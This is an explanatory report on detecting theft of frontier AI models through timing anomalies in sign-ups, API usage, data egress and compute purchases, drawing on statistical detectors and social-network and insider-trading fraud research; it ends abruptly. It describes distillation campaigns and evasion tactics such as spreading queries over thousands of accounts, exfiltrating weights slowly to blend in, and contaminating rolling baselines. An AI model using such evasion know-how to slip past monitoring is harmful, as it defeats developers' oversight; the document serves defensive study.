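# Unusual timing in accounts, usage and computing purchases as a warning that an AI model has been stolen

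## What can be stolen from an AI company, and what traces would the theft leave in time?

Model theft is taking an artificial intelligence model, or the abilities that make it valuable, without permission from the company that built it. The most likely victims are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the few other developers of frontier models, the most capable models of their day. The company still has its model after the theft, but it may notice a timing anomaly, meaning activity whose moment, rate or synchrony differs from what one would expect for that time. For example, several hundred accounts might open in one afternoon, an engineer might download files in the week before resigning, or an obscure firm might rent thousands of chips at short notice. Timing is appealing as an early warning because logs and invoices record when these events happened before anyone knows what they meant. How much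 warning it gives depends a good deal on what the thief is taking.

### The model and the way customers reach it

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, consists of its weights, which are a very long list of numbers, and its architecture, which is the plan for combining them. The developer trains the model by having computers repeatedly adjust the weights using an enormous body of text. The research organisation RAND (2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023, but estimated that running a finished model costs less than half a cent for about 750 words. Someone who steals the weights avoids the training cost and needs only computing power and the architecture to use them. RAND considers the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights, because many staff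 have to know it and it is small enough for an engineer to remember.

Ordinary customers never receive the weights of these models. They use an application programming interface (API), a connection over which the customer's software sends a request and the company's servers return a reply, which together make one exchange. This lets the company keep control of the weights, but it also has to keep machines that hold them connected to the outside world around the clock.

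Customers keep the replies they receive from a model, and those replies can be used to train another model. Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation, and developers routinely and legitimately distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. A distillation campaign is the organised, unauthorised collection of a model's outputs in order to train another model. Such campaigns are tempting because a frontier model is expensive to train and cheap to query, according to *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026).

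### Three kinds of theft

Copying the weights is the most serious of the three. Security specialists call this exfiltration, which means moving protected data out of the systems meant to hold it. The thief may be an intruder or an insider, meaning an employee, contractor or partner with legitimate access. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) identifies badly configured storage as another route out. Once the file has left, the company cannot retrieve the copy or see how it is used. Few cases are known. RAND counted at least one leading model, and arguably two, that had leaked irreversibly by 2024, citing press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

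In a distillation campaign, the thief collects a large number of questions and answers from a model and trains another model on them, without taking the original's weights. The training takes chips and time, and it produces a different model with some of the original's abilities. Such campaigns are far better documented than weight theft. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese laboratories drew more than 16 million exchanges from its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September 2026 three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of similar conduct. Whether distillation counts as theft is disputed. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusation and called distillation a neutral, widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*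 (2026).

Unauthorised use takes only the service. Someone sends requests with a stolen password, or buys access from a proxy reseller, a business that resells a model through accounts it controls (the US agencies call these "transfer stations"). Anthropic does not sell commercial access to Claude in China, so resellers have a ready market there. It found one network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Many of the people using such accounts presumably want help with code or a letter. This loss stops when the company closes the account.

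Distillation and the resale of access overlap in practice. A laboratory that runs a distillation campaign will often get its access from a reseller, and the 20,000-account network mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. A burst of new accounts is therefore decent evidence of rule-breaking, but much weaker evidence that somebody is training a rival model. Weight theft is more distinct and calls for different defences. Google DeepMind's plan *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) treats only limits on who can reach the weights as protection against stealing the system, and puts the monitoring of users under a separate heading, protection against misuse through the API.

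Algorithmic insights, the methods and design know-how that make models better, are also worth stealing but fit none of these categories. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that this knowledge does not sit in any single file, and that some of it can leave through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. A conversation in a café leaves no log entry, so a search for unusual timing in the logs would not find it.

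### What each theft leaves behind, and who can see it

A theft might leave traces in five kinds of record. The table lists the traces each type of theft could leave before, during and after the act, though any one theft may leave only one or two.

| Record | Copying the weights | Distillation campaign | Unauthorised use | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account creation | None needed | Before: batches of similar accounts. During: new accounts replace banned ones | Before: a reseller opens accounts in bulk. None if the thief uses someone else's | Model company, cloud provider, payment firm |
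| API usage | None needed | During: accounts run in step, at full volume from the first day. After: traffic stops or moves to a newer model | During: an account becomes busy at hours its owner does not keep | Model company, cloud provider, reseller |
| Staff file access | Before: requests for new permissions. During: unusual reading or copying of weight files | None | None, unless an employee lends out access | Model company |
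| Outgoing data | During: up to terabytes leave, in one burst or in small portions | During: ordinary replies, spread over many accounts | During: ordinary replies | Model company, cloud provider |
| Computing power | Before or after: the thief buys or rents chips to run the model | Before or after: the thief buys or rents chips to train and run the new model | None: the victim's own chips do the work | Cloud provider, chip seller, government where export rules apply |

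The API row is the most detailed because the US agencies published a list of signals to watch for. Paganini (2026), in *US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models*, reports several that directly concern time, including usage that runs day and night without a human's idle hours, and new accounts that reach their maximum at once, whereas honest customers build up gradually. Both have innocent explanations. A business that uses a model in an automated process will also run it overnight, and eSecurity Planet notes that heavy corporate workloads produce some of the same signals, so volume alone cannot establish bad intent. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* gives the example of a customer who looks like a distiller because they test a model from ten accounts.

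Outgoing data ought to be the best trace of weight theft, but slow copying may be hard to tell from normal traffic. The weights of a frontier model fill terabytes, and RAND expects their size to make copying easier to notice. However, the servers that answer customers also hold the weights, and *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that hundreds of gigabytes often pass through the data centres housing such servers in a day. If the normal flow is 300 gigabytes a day, a terabyte (1,000 gigabytes) leaving overnight would more than quadruple it, and somebody would surely ask why. The same terabyte leaving over a hundred days would add about 3 percent to each day's traffic, which is easy to mistake for growth.

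No single party can see all of these traces. The model company knows its own staff and API traffic but can't see a stranger's chip purchases. A cloud provider or chip seller sees the order but doesn't know whose model will run on the hardware. Where customers reach a model through a cloud platform, that platform may hold their registration details, and a payment firm may be best placed to notice one card behind forty accounts. Sometimes a partner notices first. Just Security reports that in 2024 Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to the Chinese company DeepSeek taking large volumes of data out through OpenAI's API. The agencies want companies to pool such observations, but SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that competing laboratories have no established way to do so. Until they have one,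 the close timing of, say, a surge of API traffic in March and a large chip rental in April may go unnoticed because different companies hold the records.

### Sensitive events

A sensitive event is a dated occurrence that changes either the value of stealing or the opportunity to do it. The release of a new model raises the value. A breach of the company's network creates an opportunity, and a resignation means that the departing employee's opportunity will soon end, along with their access.

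Investigators can reason from such an event in either direction. They can start from a known event and look harder at whatever happens near it. Anthropic released a new model during one of the three campaigns, the one it attributes to the Chinese company MiniMax, and nearly half of that campaign's traffic moved to the new model within 24 hours. But honest customers also rush to try a new model on the day it is released, so closeness to the event is evidence only to the extent that thieves react differently from everyone else, for instance by moving faster or in a more coordinated way.

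The reverse inference goes from odd activity to a possible event that nobody has noticed. If an account that has kept office hours for a year begins sending requests all night, perhaps someone has stolen its password. If several servers start sending out more data than usual on the same evening, perhaps an intruder got in that evening. This inference is more valuable because it could uncover a theft the company doesn't know about, but it is also less reliable. A large company has product launches, staff departures and software faults every week, so anyone who looks for an event near a given date will nearly always find one.

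### The vocabulary of alarms

People easily confuse a few properties of alarms, whether the alarm is in a shop or on an API. Suppose that 1,000 people leave a department store in a day and five of them are carrying something they have not paid for. The base rate, the share of cases that involve theft, is 0.5 percent. A gate at the door beeps for four of the five thieves. It also beeps for 2 percent of the honest customers, or about 20 people, because cashiers sometimes forget to remove a tag. That 2 percent is the false-positive rate, the share of innocent cases that raise an alarm. Only four of the roughly 24 beeps are for thieves, so the gate's precision, the share of its alarms that are real, is about one in six.

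Honest customers set off most of the gate's beeps, although people who hear that it stays silent for 98 percent of them tend to assume that a beep means a thief. The rarer thieves are, the larger the share of beeps that are false alarms.

Detection delay is the time from the start of a theft to the alarm. If a man pockets a watch in a shop at three o'clock and the gate beeps at ten past, the delay is ten minutes, and the guard can still stop him. A stocktake at the end of the month would find the same loss with almost perfect precision, but far too late to stop him.

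An AI company must decide what counts as one case before it can interpret a detector's false-positive rate. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) judges requests in batches called traffic windows, which may hold the requests of one account, a group of accounts, or the whole API over a short interval. At a false-positive rate of 2 percent, a single weekly check on the whole stream gives about one false alarm a year, while a weekly check on each of a million accounts gives some 20,000 a week. The base rate, meaning the share of cases that involve theft, also depends on the unit, and it differs greatly between the three kinds of theft. A company may face unauthorised use every day and never lose its weights.

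### Trigger and corroboration

Timing can serve as a trigger or as corroboration in an investigation. It is a trigger when it raises the first alarm, before anyone suspects the account or person, as it would under the agencies' advice to flag new accounts that jump straight to maximum usage. It is corroboration when it supports a suspicion that came from another source, as many do. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists the company's detection tools, enforcement team, intelligence partners and open sources as the ways the company first learns of misuse. In the MiniMax case, Anthropic made the attribution from technical data attached to the requests and from the infrastructure behind them, and checked the timings against MiniMax's public product roadmap as confirmation.

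Using timing to trigger an investigation and using it to corroborate an existing suspicion call for different standards because the base rates of theft differ. A trigger has to screen everybody, and nearly all of them are innocent, so even a small false-positive rate produces many false alarms. Corroboration deals with a handful of accounts or people who already look suspicious for other reasons. Theft is no longer rare in this group, so a coincidence of dates that would mean little across a million customers can be meaningful evidence. However, investigators cannot use the same coincidence for both purposes in one case. If an employee became a suspect because of the odd hour of a download, that hour is not further evidence of guilt, and investigators need something new, such as the contents of the files.

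Corroboration can also arrive at any time, even months after the loss, which is too late for an early warning. A case in which the dates fitted very well once investigators had a suspect is good evidence that timing helps to identify a thief, but very little evidence that timing would have raised the alarm.

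## How does one decide that activity is unusual for its time?

Before treating a coincidence of dates as evidence, an analyst has to estimate how much activity would have occurred on that date anyway. Statisticians have several methods for this, most of them taken from work on factories, stock markets and web experiments. The methods differ mainly in whether the analyst already knows which date to examine and whether the disturbance is short or lasting.

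### The baseline

The baseline is the activity a company expects when nothing is wrong. A plain average makes a poor baseline because usage follows the working week, the growth of the business and the calendar of launches and holidays. A simple correction multiplies the average by a factor for each:

expected = recent average × weekday factor × growth factor × event factor

Suppose a company averages 100,000 sign-ups a day, grows by 1 percent a week and usually gets 80 percent of its daily average on Sundays. If no event is planned next Sunday, it should expect 100,000 × 1.01 × 0.8 = 80,800 sign-ups. If 95,000 people sign up, that is 14,200 more than expected, even though it is below the daily average.

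Whether 14,200 is a lot depends on how far Sundays usually stray from their forecasts. The standard deviation measures that typical spread, and dividing by it gives the standardised deviation, or z-score:

z = (observed − expected) / standard deviation

If the spread for Sundays is 4,000, this Sunday has a z-score of 3.55. If forecast errors follow the normal distribution (the bell curve), a daily z-score exceeds 3 by chance only about once in 740 days, so someone should probably investigate this Sunday's activity.

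Real traffic has more extreme days than a bell curve predicts. Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, treats a z-score of 3 as unusual by convention but raises an alarm only above 6. Khilar also found that busy production traffic needed its own threshold. A safer approach is to base the threshold on the company's own history instead of a bell curve, for instance by using the level that only 1 percent of past normal weeks exceeded.

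Even a threshold of that kind goes out of date. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, thresholds set on the early weeks of a public chat log were meant to flag 1 percent of normal weeks, but they flagged 12 percent of later ones. Using a lagged baseline, which compares each week with the four before it, and drawing thresholds from whole past weeks reduced one detector's false alarms to 0.7 percent of weeks. The other detectors still gave false alarms in 2.9 to 14.2 percent of weeks.

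If a theft lasts long enough, a baseline that keeps updating will include it as normal activity. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* measured this effect by mixing attack requests into the history that was supposed to contain only honest ones. When attacks made up 5 percent of that history, the false-positive rate rose from 1.1 to 62.7 percent, and the detector caught almost none of the traffic that contained the same 5 percent share of attacks. A company is therefore better off keeping an old, frozen baseline alongside the rolling one.

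Some disturbances affect every account at once. For example, a busy server slows all its answers, which makes unrelated accounts appear to act together. Khilar subtracts this site-wide effect before comparing accounts, so only the behaviour peculiar to a few of them remains.

### Testing a window around a known date

An event study is the natural method when the analyst already has a date in mind. Financial economists use it to measure how a market reacts to news. The version closest to usage data is the volume event study. EventStudyTools, a website about the method, describes it as a test of whether an asset traded unusually heavily around a defined event, such as a merger announcement.

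The analyst first picks an estimation window, say 100 days that end a few weeks before the event, and calculates the expected volume and its standard deviation from those days. The gap of a few weeks keeps early leaks out of the baseline. The analyst then picks an event window, perhaps from five days before the event to five days after, and finds the abnormal volume for each day in it:

abnormal volume = actual volume − expected volume

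The test adds these up over the window and compares the total with its usual spread:

z = (sum of abnormal volumes) / (standard deviation × √number of days)

The sum of the daily deviations is divided by the square root of the number of days because independent daily errors partly cancel. If volume runs 0.7 standard deviations high on each of 11 days, no single day would stand out, but the z-score for the whole window is 0.7 × 11 / √11, or about 2.3. Chance alone would produce a score that high about one time in a hundred.

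That figure is too optimistic in practice because busy days tend to follow busy days, so their errors cancel less than the formula implies, especially over longer windows. A better method is to calculate the same sum for many past windows in which nothing happened and rank the new sum among them.

An event study also needs a date that the analyst chose for a reason other than the activity being tested, such as a resignation or a known breach. If the analyst tries 50 unrelated dates, there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one will pass a test with a 1 percent false-positive rate, even if no theft occurred. The method is therefore better for corroborating a suspicion than for raising the first alarm.

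### Adding up small deviations

A company that doesn't know when a theft began can use the cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which the British statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 and which factories use to catch machines drifting out of adjustment. It keeps a running total of the z-scores:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + today's z − k)

The allowance k is usually half the shift one wants to catch. On ordinary days z averages zero, so subtracting k keeps bringing the total back down. After a lasting rise in z, the total climbs, and the alarm goes off when it passes a limit, h.

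Suppose a hypothetical company averages 100,000 sign-ups a day, with a standard deviation of 5,000, and a thief begins to open 3,500 accounts every day. This raises the daily average by 0.7 standard deviations. With k at 0.35 and h at 7, the test would take about 19 days on average to raise the alarm, and it would give a false alarm about once in 1,200 days if the daily errors were independent and normal. A rule that raises the alarm when a single day's z-score exceeds 3 would take about 93 days and give more false alarms.

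Nineteen days is a long time for this kind of theft, though. A thief opening 3,500 accounts a day would match the 24,000 accounts of the three campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in about a week, when the running total would probably still be well short of the limit. CUSUM is good at finding a modest rise that lasts for weeks, but such a rise in sign-ups would have to be much larger than anything in those campaigns.

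### Checking every day without more false alarms

An ordinary statistical test has its stated false-positive rate only if the data are tested once. A monitoring team tests every day, or every minute, and each test is another chance for a false alarm. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated a survey with no real effect and tested the results after every ten respondents, from the 100th to the 2,500th. The ordinary test had a nominal false-positive rate of 5 percent, but by the end it had produced a false positive in about 35 percent of the simulations. An anytime-valid test, which allows for repeated testing, stayed below 5 percent.

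Companies that run experiments on their websites ran into this problem early. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) called ordinary results "wholly unreliable" when people make decisions while watching the numbers come in. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) describes how Adobe built anytime-valid methods into a commercial product.

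A simple anytime-valid test works like a series of bets. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, use one to check a model's outputs, but the same arithmetic works for sign-ups. Evidence starts at 1, and after each observation the monitor multiplies it by

factor = 1 + b × (A − q)

where A is 1 if a suspicious event occurred and 0 if not, q is the highest rate at which such events plausibly happen in honest traffic, and b is the size of the bet, which the monitor must fix before it sees the observation. The alarm goes off when the evidence reaches 1/α, where α is the chance of a false alarm that the company will accept.

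If a "high" day is one whose sign-ups fall in the top 5 percent for that kind of day, then q is 0.05. With b set to 10, a high day multiplies the evidence by 10.5, and any other day halves it. In honest traffic the average factor is 0.05 × 10.5 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 1. With α at 1 percent, the alarm level is 100, and two high days in a row at the start would reach it, since 10.5 × 10.5 is about 110.

The guarantee comes from Ville's inequality, a 1939 theorem. A gambler who starts with one pound and makes only fair bets has at most a 1 percent chance of ever holding 100 pounds, however long they play. Likewise, honest traffic has at most a 1 percent chance of ever pushing the evidence to 100, no matter how often the team checks.

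This version is slow to detect a theft that follows a long quiet spell. After 20 ordinary days the evidence would be below one millionth, and if a theft began then, it would take eight high days in a row to raise the alarm. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues avoid much of this delay by betting nothing unless earlier observations have run above the honest rate. Another solution is to reset the evidence to 1 whenever it falls below that, much as CUSUM resets its total to zero whenever it would go negative.

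*E-detectors* (2022) develops this second approach into a general method that works even if the data don't follow a bell curve and the observations aren't independent. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) shows that the classic CUSUM is one case of this method. The method's guarantee is weaker than Ville's because it only sets a minimum for the average time between false alarms, so a company that watches for long enough should still expect some.

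Correcting for repeated looks at the data delays detection. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* compared a plain weekly threshold with an anytime-valid one on the same detector, which reads requests rather than timings. The plain threshold caught a simple distillation campaign in the first week, and the anytime-valid threshold caught it in the third. But the plain threshold also gave a false alarm within 16 weeks in a quarter of the runs that contained no campaign.

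The same work gives a rule for the shortest average delay that any such test can achieve:

delay ≈ ln(1/α) / D

Here D is the average evidence per period, which depends on how much traffic during a theft differs from normal traffic. For a shift of d standard deviations in normally distributed data, D is d²/2. The 3,500 daily accounts give a D of 0.245, so at α = 1 percent the delay is about 19 days. A thief who opened twice as many accounts a day would be detected in under five days, and one who opened half as many would be detected in about 75. Under this rule, blending in with honest users delays detection but prevents it only if no difference from normal traffic remains.

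### When a release draws everyone at once

A new model attracts both honest newcomers and thieves on the day it is released, which makes every method based on volume less reliable. A company can't just exclude release days, because thieves are likely to be active then, as they were in the MiniMax campaign.

Suppose the same invented company releases a model and sign-ups rise to 300,000 for the day. The company has to forecast sign-ups for such a day from earlier releases, but there may be only five or six of these, no two quite alike. An error of 10 percent, or 30,000 sign-ups, would not be unusual. Suppose also that a thief opens 3,500 accounts that day and immediately sends as many requests through each as the company allows. Normally, only 1 in 1,000 honest new users does this.

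| Invented example | Ordinary day | Release day |
|---|---|---|
| Expected sign-ups | 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Typical forecast error | 5,000 | 30,000 |
| 3,500 fraudulent accounts, measured in forecast errors | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Honest newcomers at the maximum at once | 100 | 300 |
| All newcomers at the maximum at once | 3,600 | 3,800 |

On an ordinary day, the extra 3,500 accounts amount to 0.7 standard deviations, which is well within the usual variation. On release day, they are hard to notice among the other sign-ups. The company would have no reason to suspect anything from the number of sign-ups, and if it did suspect something, only about one in 85 accounts picked at random from release day would be fraudulent.

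The company expects 300 newcomers to go straight to the maximum and finds about 3,800. Chance alone would move that count by only about 17 either way (the square root of 300). Even if the honest rate behind the expected 300 were uncertain by half, the excess would be more than 20 times the uncertainty. About 92 percent of the accounts in this group are fraudulent, so an investigator who opened ten of them would probably find about nine cases of fraud.

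The figure of 1 in 1,000 may be wrong for a release day if the company measured it on ordinary days, because businesses rush to test a new model and some will use it as heavily as their allowance permits. If 1 in 80 honest newcomers did this on release day, about 3,750 such accounts would appear, and the excess would be just as clear even though none of them were thieves. The company needs the rate from past release days, and it still has to look at some of the accounts.

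Volume alone is therefore a weak signal, especially on the days that matter most. Timing becomes a strong signal when the company combines it with behaviour that is rare among honest customers at the same moment. Examples include going straight to the maximum, or a group of accounts taking turns as if one program were driving them. Khilar detects this turn-taking from the start and finish times of the accounts' requests.

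### Reading the requests themselves

Other detectors are based on the content of customers' requests, not their timing. One, account-aware distribution discrepancy (ADD), comes from research on image classifiers, which are models that label pictures. A thief can copy a classifier by sending it thousands of pictures and training another model on the labels. The thief rarely has the original training pictures, so the pictures sent tend to look different from them. In one test, *D-ADD* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) simulated a thief who used photographs of rooms to copy a model that identifies flowers.

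ADD compares each account's recent pictures with the training pictures. The classifier already turns every picture into a list of numbers, called features. For each label, the company stores the average of the training features (m) and their covariance (M), which describes how they vary together. It also keeps the features of each account's latest 16 or 32 pictures, groups them by the label they received, and calculates the same two quantities, a and A. The distance between the two groups is the squared Fréchet distance:

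d = ‖m − a‖² + tr[M + A − 2(MA)^½]

The first term measures how far apart the averages are, and the second measures how differently the features spread around those averages. Here tr is the sum of the entries on a matrix's diagonal. The account's score is the sum of these distances over all the labels, each weighted by its share of the account's pictures. If the score passes a threshold, the service starts returning random labels, which ruin the copy.

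Looking at a group of pictures helps because a single one can mislead. An honest customer may send a very odd photograph, and a thief may send one that could have come from the training set. When Mei and colleagues set ADD's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 5 percent of honest queries, it missed between 0 and 4.8 percent of malicious ones across five classifiers. In a harder test, where the honest pictures also differed from the training set, it missed 2 to 6 percent.

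These are good results for images, but they may not carry over to a chatbot. A language model has no fixed list of labels, and its honest customers ask about almost anything. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* tested the original version of PRADA, an older detector from image research, on text requests. It flagged 51.6 percent of honest users and 49 percent of attackers, which is no better than chance.

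The detector that the same paper proposes was built for text. It converts each request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and then compares a batch of new requests with batches of past honest ones. The measure, called maximum mean discrepancy, is

MMD² = average similarity within the new batch + average similarity within the honest batch − 2 × average similarity between the two

This is close to zero if both batches come from the same kind of traffic. In tests with batches of 1,500 requests, the detector flagged 0.3 percent of honest batches and every batch that came entirely from an attacker. When attack requests made up only 5 percent of a batch, it flagged 59 percent of these large batches, but only about 1 percent of batches of 100 requests in a separate test.

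Detectors like these can find a campaign even when its timing is ordinary. Scrambling the timestamps within a batch would not change its MMD score. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which looks harmless on its own but becomes suspicious when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. If those requests were spread evenly over several weeks, they might barely change a chart of daily usage.

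But a shared subject does not prove theft either. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* reports that honest groups running a standard mathematics test from three or ten accounts set off one detector in about 80 percent of weeks, as often as distillation did. Honest people also turn to the same subject at once without coordinating, just as many sign up at once on a release day. A homework deadline, for example, sends hundreds of students to the same problems.

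Another limit of ADD is that it judges one account at a time. Mei and colleagues acknowledge that a thief could spread requests over many accounts, but argue that evading ADD would take thousands of them and that the cost of setting them up would deter thieves. The 24,000 fraudulent accounts in the Anthropic case suggest that this cost does not deter every thief.

Proxy resellers are even harder to detect from the content of requests, because many of their requests come from real users. If the mix matches honest traffic closely enough, monitoring content alone cannot distinguish the two. However, the company can still compare the reseller accounts' opening dates, daily usage patterns and starting volumes with its baseline.

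## What have fraud and market investigators learned from timing?

Social networks have compared the timing of activity across accounts for more than a decade, and financial economists have studied suspiciously early trades since at least the early 1980s. Both have tested their methods on far more cases than any AI company has published, and some of their results are very good. But they could check their suspicions in ways that an AI company often can't.

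### Fake accounts that act together

A business's or celebrity's Facebook page looks popular when it has many "likes", so some people sell fake ones. *CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013) describes a detector that Facebook used against these sellers. Facebook's other defences made accounts hard to obtain, so sellers had to reuse the same accounts for many customers. As a result, the same accounts liked the same pages at about the same times, which the paper calls lockstep behaviour.

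A group is in lockstep if at least n accounts have all liked the same m pages, and the group's likes for each page fall within a time window of fixed length. The user sets n, m and the window length. Each page has its own window, so a seller's accounts can still be in lockstep if they like one page in January and another in July. A looser version also catches accounts that match the group on most of the pages.

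Facebook kept its real settings secret, but Beutel and colleagues give an example with 20 accounts, five pages and a one-week window. A seller with 1,000 accounts could have them all like the first four pages at once. From the fifth page on, only 19 accounts a week could like each page without completing the pattern, so a customer who ordered 1,000 likes would wait about a year to get them all.

The team investigated 22 randomly chosen groups that CopyCatch had caught in February 2013 and found deceit in all of them. Only five consisted of fake accounts. In the other 17, someone had exploited real people's accounts, mostly through malicious browser extensions. Because the sample is small, a detector that was wrong about one group in eight would still have about a 5 percent chance of being right about all 22.

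CopyCatch works for actions that an account can perform only once, such as liking a page. A later Facebook system, SynchroTrap, also handles actions that people repeat, such as logging in. Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014), in *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*, explain how it works:

1. It records each action as an account, a time and a shared object. The object is something the attacker has to reuse, such as an internet address or the page that a customer has paid to promote.
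2. It counts two accounts' actions as a match if they involve the same object and happen within a set period, for example an hour.
3. It scores each pair of accounts over a longer period, such as a week. The score is the number of matches divided by the total number of distinct actions, counting each match once.
4. It links every pair whose score passes a threshold, and treats all accounts connected by these links as one group.
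5. It discards groups of fewer than 200 accounts.

Suppose one account uploads ten photos from an internet address in a week, another uploads 12 from the same address, and eight of these match. The score is 8 / (10 + 12 − 8), or 0.57. Two strangers who use the same café's connection and upload the same numbers of photos might match only once, for a score of 0.05.

SynchroTrap found 1,156 campaigns involving more than two million accounts in Facebook and Instagram's logs for August 2013. Facebook's security team inspected random samples of the accounts to estimate what share had been flagged correctly.

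| Activity | Campaigns | Accounts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liking Facebook pages | 201 | 730,000 | 99.0% |
| Following Instagram accounts | 531 | 589,000 | 99.7% |
| Installing Facebook apps | 74 | 164,000 | 100% |
| Uploading photos to Facebook | 29 | 120,000 | 100% |
| Logging in to Facebook | 321 | 564,000 | 100% |

Facebook's other detectors, many of which looked for abrupt changes in activity, had missed about 1.9 million of these accounts. Facebook had no earlier dedicated detector for app installs or photo uploads. The result is good evidence that synchronized activity can reveal accounts whose volume of activity looks ordinary.

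The precision is high partly because the security team set the group-size cut-off at 200, knowing from experience that nearly all the accounts in larger groups were malicious. The figures therefore don't apply to smaller groups, and they don't show how many attackers SynchroTrap missed. SynchroTrap was also fairly slow, because it looked for accounts that acted together over a sustained period. Once a week of data had come in, the weekly grouping alone took up to about 15 hours. Cao and colleagues suggest training faster detectors on the addresses and browser details of the groups SynchroTrap finds.

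Fraud investigators attribute the synchrony among attackers' accounts to economic constraints. Attackers rent or hijack a limited number of machines for a limited time, and their customers set deadlines. A distillation campaign probably faces similar pressures, because a laboratory wants its data before a training run begins and a reseller manages many accounts from a few machines.

When Cao and colleagues plotted a week of photo uploads by 450 ordinary Facebook users, the uploads were scattered across the week and came from many internet addresses. Honest use of an API may look more coordinated, because an API's customers are mostly programs. A company might legitimately run 300 accounts from one server on one schedule, and SynchroTrap's rules would put them all in one group. An AI company should therefore expect lower precision than Facebook's, unless it also checks who the customer is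 or what requests the accounts send.

### Catching accounts on the day they open

A detector that waits for accounts to misbehave together gives them time to do damage. *Detecting Fake Accounts in Online Social Networks at the Time of Registrations* (2019) describes Ianus, a system that the Chinese social network WeChat runs daily on new accounts. Ianus compares pairs of accounts for synchronised or abnormal registration patterns. It then links suspiciously similar accounts in a network, where fake accounts have many links to one another and honest accounts have few or none.

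Ianus flags about 400,000 of every million new accounts, and WeChat's security team found that, on average, more than 96 percent of them were fake. No other detector described here works as early. An AI company holds the same kind of registration data that Ianus uses.

However, this precision depends on WeChat's very high base rate. At 96 percent precision, the 400,000 flagged accounts include 384,000 fake ones and 16,000 honest ones. That leaves at most 616,000 honest accounts in the million, so Ianus wrongly flags at least 2.6 percent of them. If an AI company used a detector with the same false-positive rate, and only one in 1,000 of its new accounts was fraudulent, the detector would flag about 26,000 honest accounts in every million. Even if it also caught all 1,000 fraudulent ones, its precision would be below 4 percent. The company's real base rate may be much higher, particularly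 if new accounts come with free credit, but it needs to estimate that rate before it can expect results like WeChat's.

Checks at registration also miss accounts that honest customers open and thieves later take over. Most groups in the CopyCatch sample involved such accounts.

### Trading before takeovers

Market investigators usually start from a known date. When one company announces that it will buy another, the target's share price usually jumps. Someone who knows about the deal beforehand can profit by buying a call option, which is the right to buy a share at a fixed price until a certain date. If the fixed price is above the current one, the option is cheap, and its value can multiply when the deal is announced.

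Augustin, Brenner and Subrahmanyam (2017), in *Informed Options Trading prior to Takeover Announcements*, looked for such purchases before 1,859 US takeovers announced between 1996 and 2012. In an event study, they used trading from 90 to 30 days before each announcement to forecast normal volume, then compared that forecast with actual volume in the last 30 days. The forecast allowed for activity in the whole options market, expected market volatility, and movements in the target's share price and the wider market.

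Call-option volume was abnormal before 467 of 1,859 takeover announcements, or 25 percent. A test at the 5 percent level would flag up to about 93 deals by chance, but the share was still 24 percent after a correction for such false positives. Similar companies without a takeover showed no comparable rise. Most of the apparently informed trading took place in the last five to ten days before the announcement.

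Augustin and colleagues then looked for lawful explanations. They found news or rumours of a takeover in only 40 of the 467 cases, and in 17, investors had recently disclosed buying large stakes. The companies' registered insiders, such as directors, had reported no options trades in the 30 days. The researchers also excluded deals with unusual trading in the shares themselves, which left 236 that public information was unlikely to explain.

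Few of these deals led to legal action. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, brought insider-trading cases over 43 of the 467 deals (about 9 percent) and 24 of the 236 (about 10 percent). Those rates are only slightly above the 8 percent for the whole sample. That 8 percent amounts to roughly 150 deals, and in about 100 of them the volume of call options had looked normal.

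One explanation is that the SEC overlooked a useful signal or couldn't prove what it suspected. Augustin and colleagues lean towards this view, because the illegal option trades in SEC cases closely resembled the abnormal trading in their sample. Another is that much of the unusual volume had a lawful cause that the researchers couldn't see. The lawsuits can't show which explanation is right, because the SEC may prefer cases that are large or easy to prove. The 25 percent figure measures how often trading was unusual, and the share that was criminal could be much lower.

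The test also depends on knowing the announcement date. Suppose a regulator didn't know which companies were about to receive an offer, and ran the test on 3,000 companies in every 30-day period of the year. At the 5 percent level, those 36,000 tests would produce about 1,800 false alarms, while the 467 deals average only about 27 a year. So the test, though informative after an announcement, would be nearly useless for predicting one, at least without a much stricter threshold.

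### Bets on AI launches

Some people now place similar early trades on news from AI companies. Prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi sell contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, for example if a company releases a model by a certain day. Polymarket's trades appear on a public ledger under wallet addresses instead of names, so anyone can see when a bet was made, but it is hard to tell who made it.

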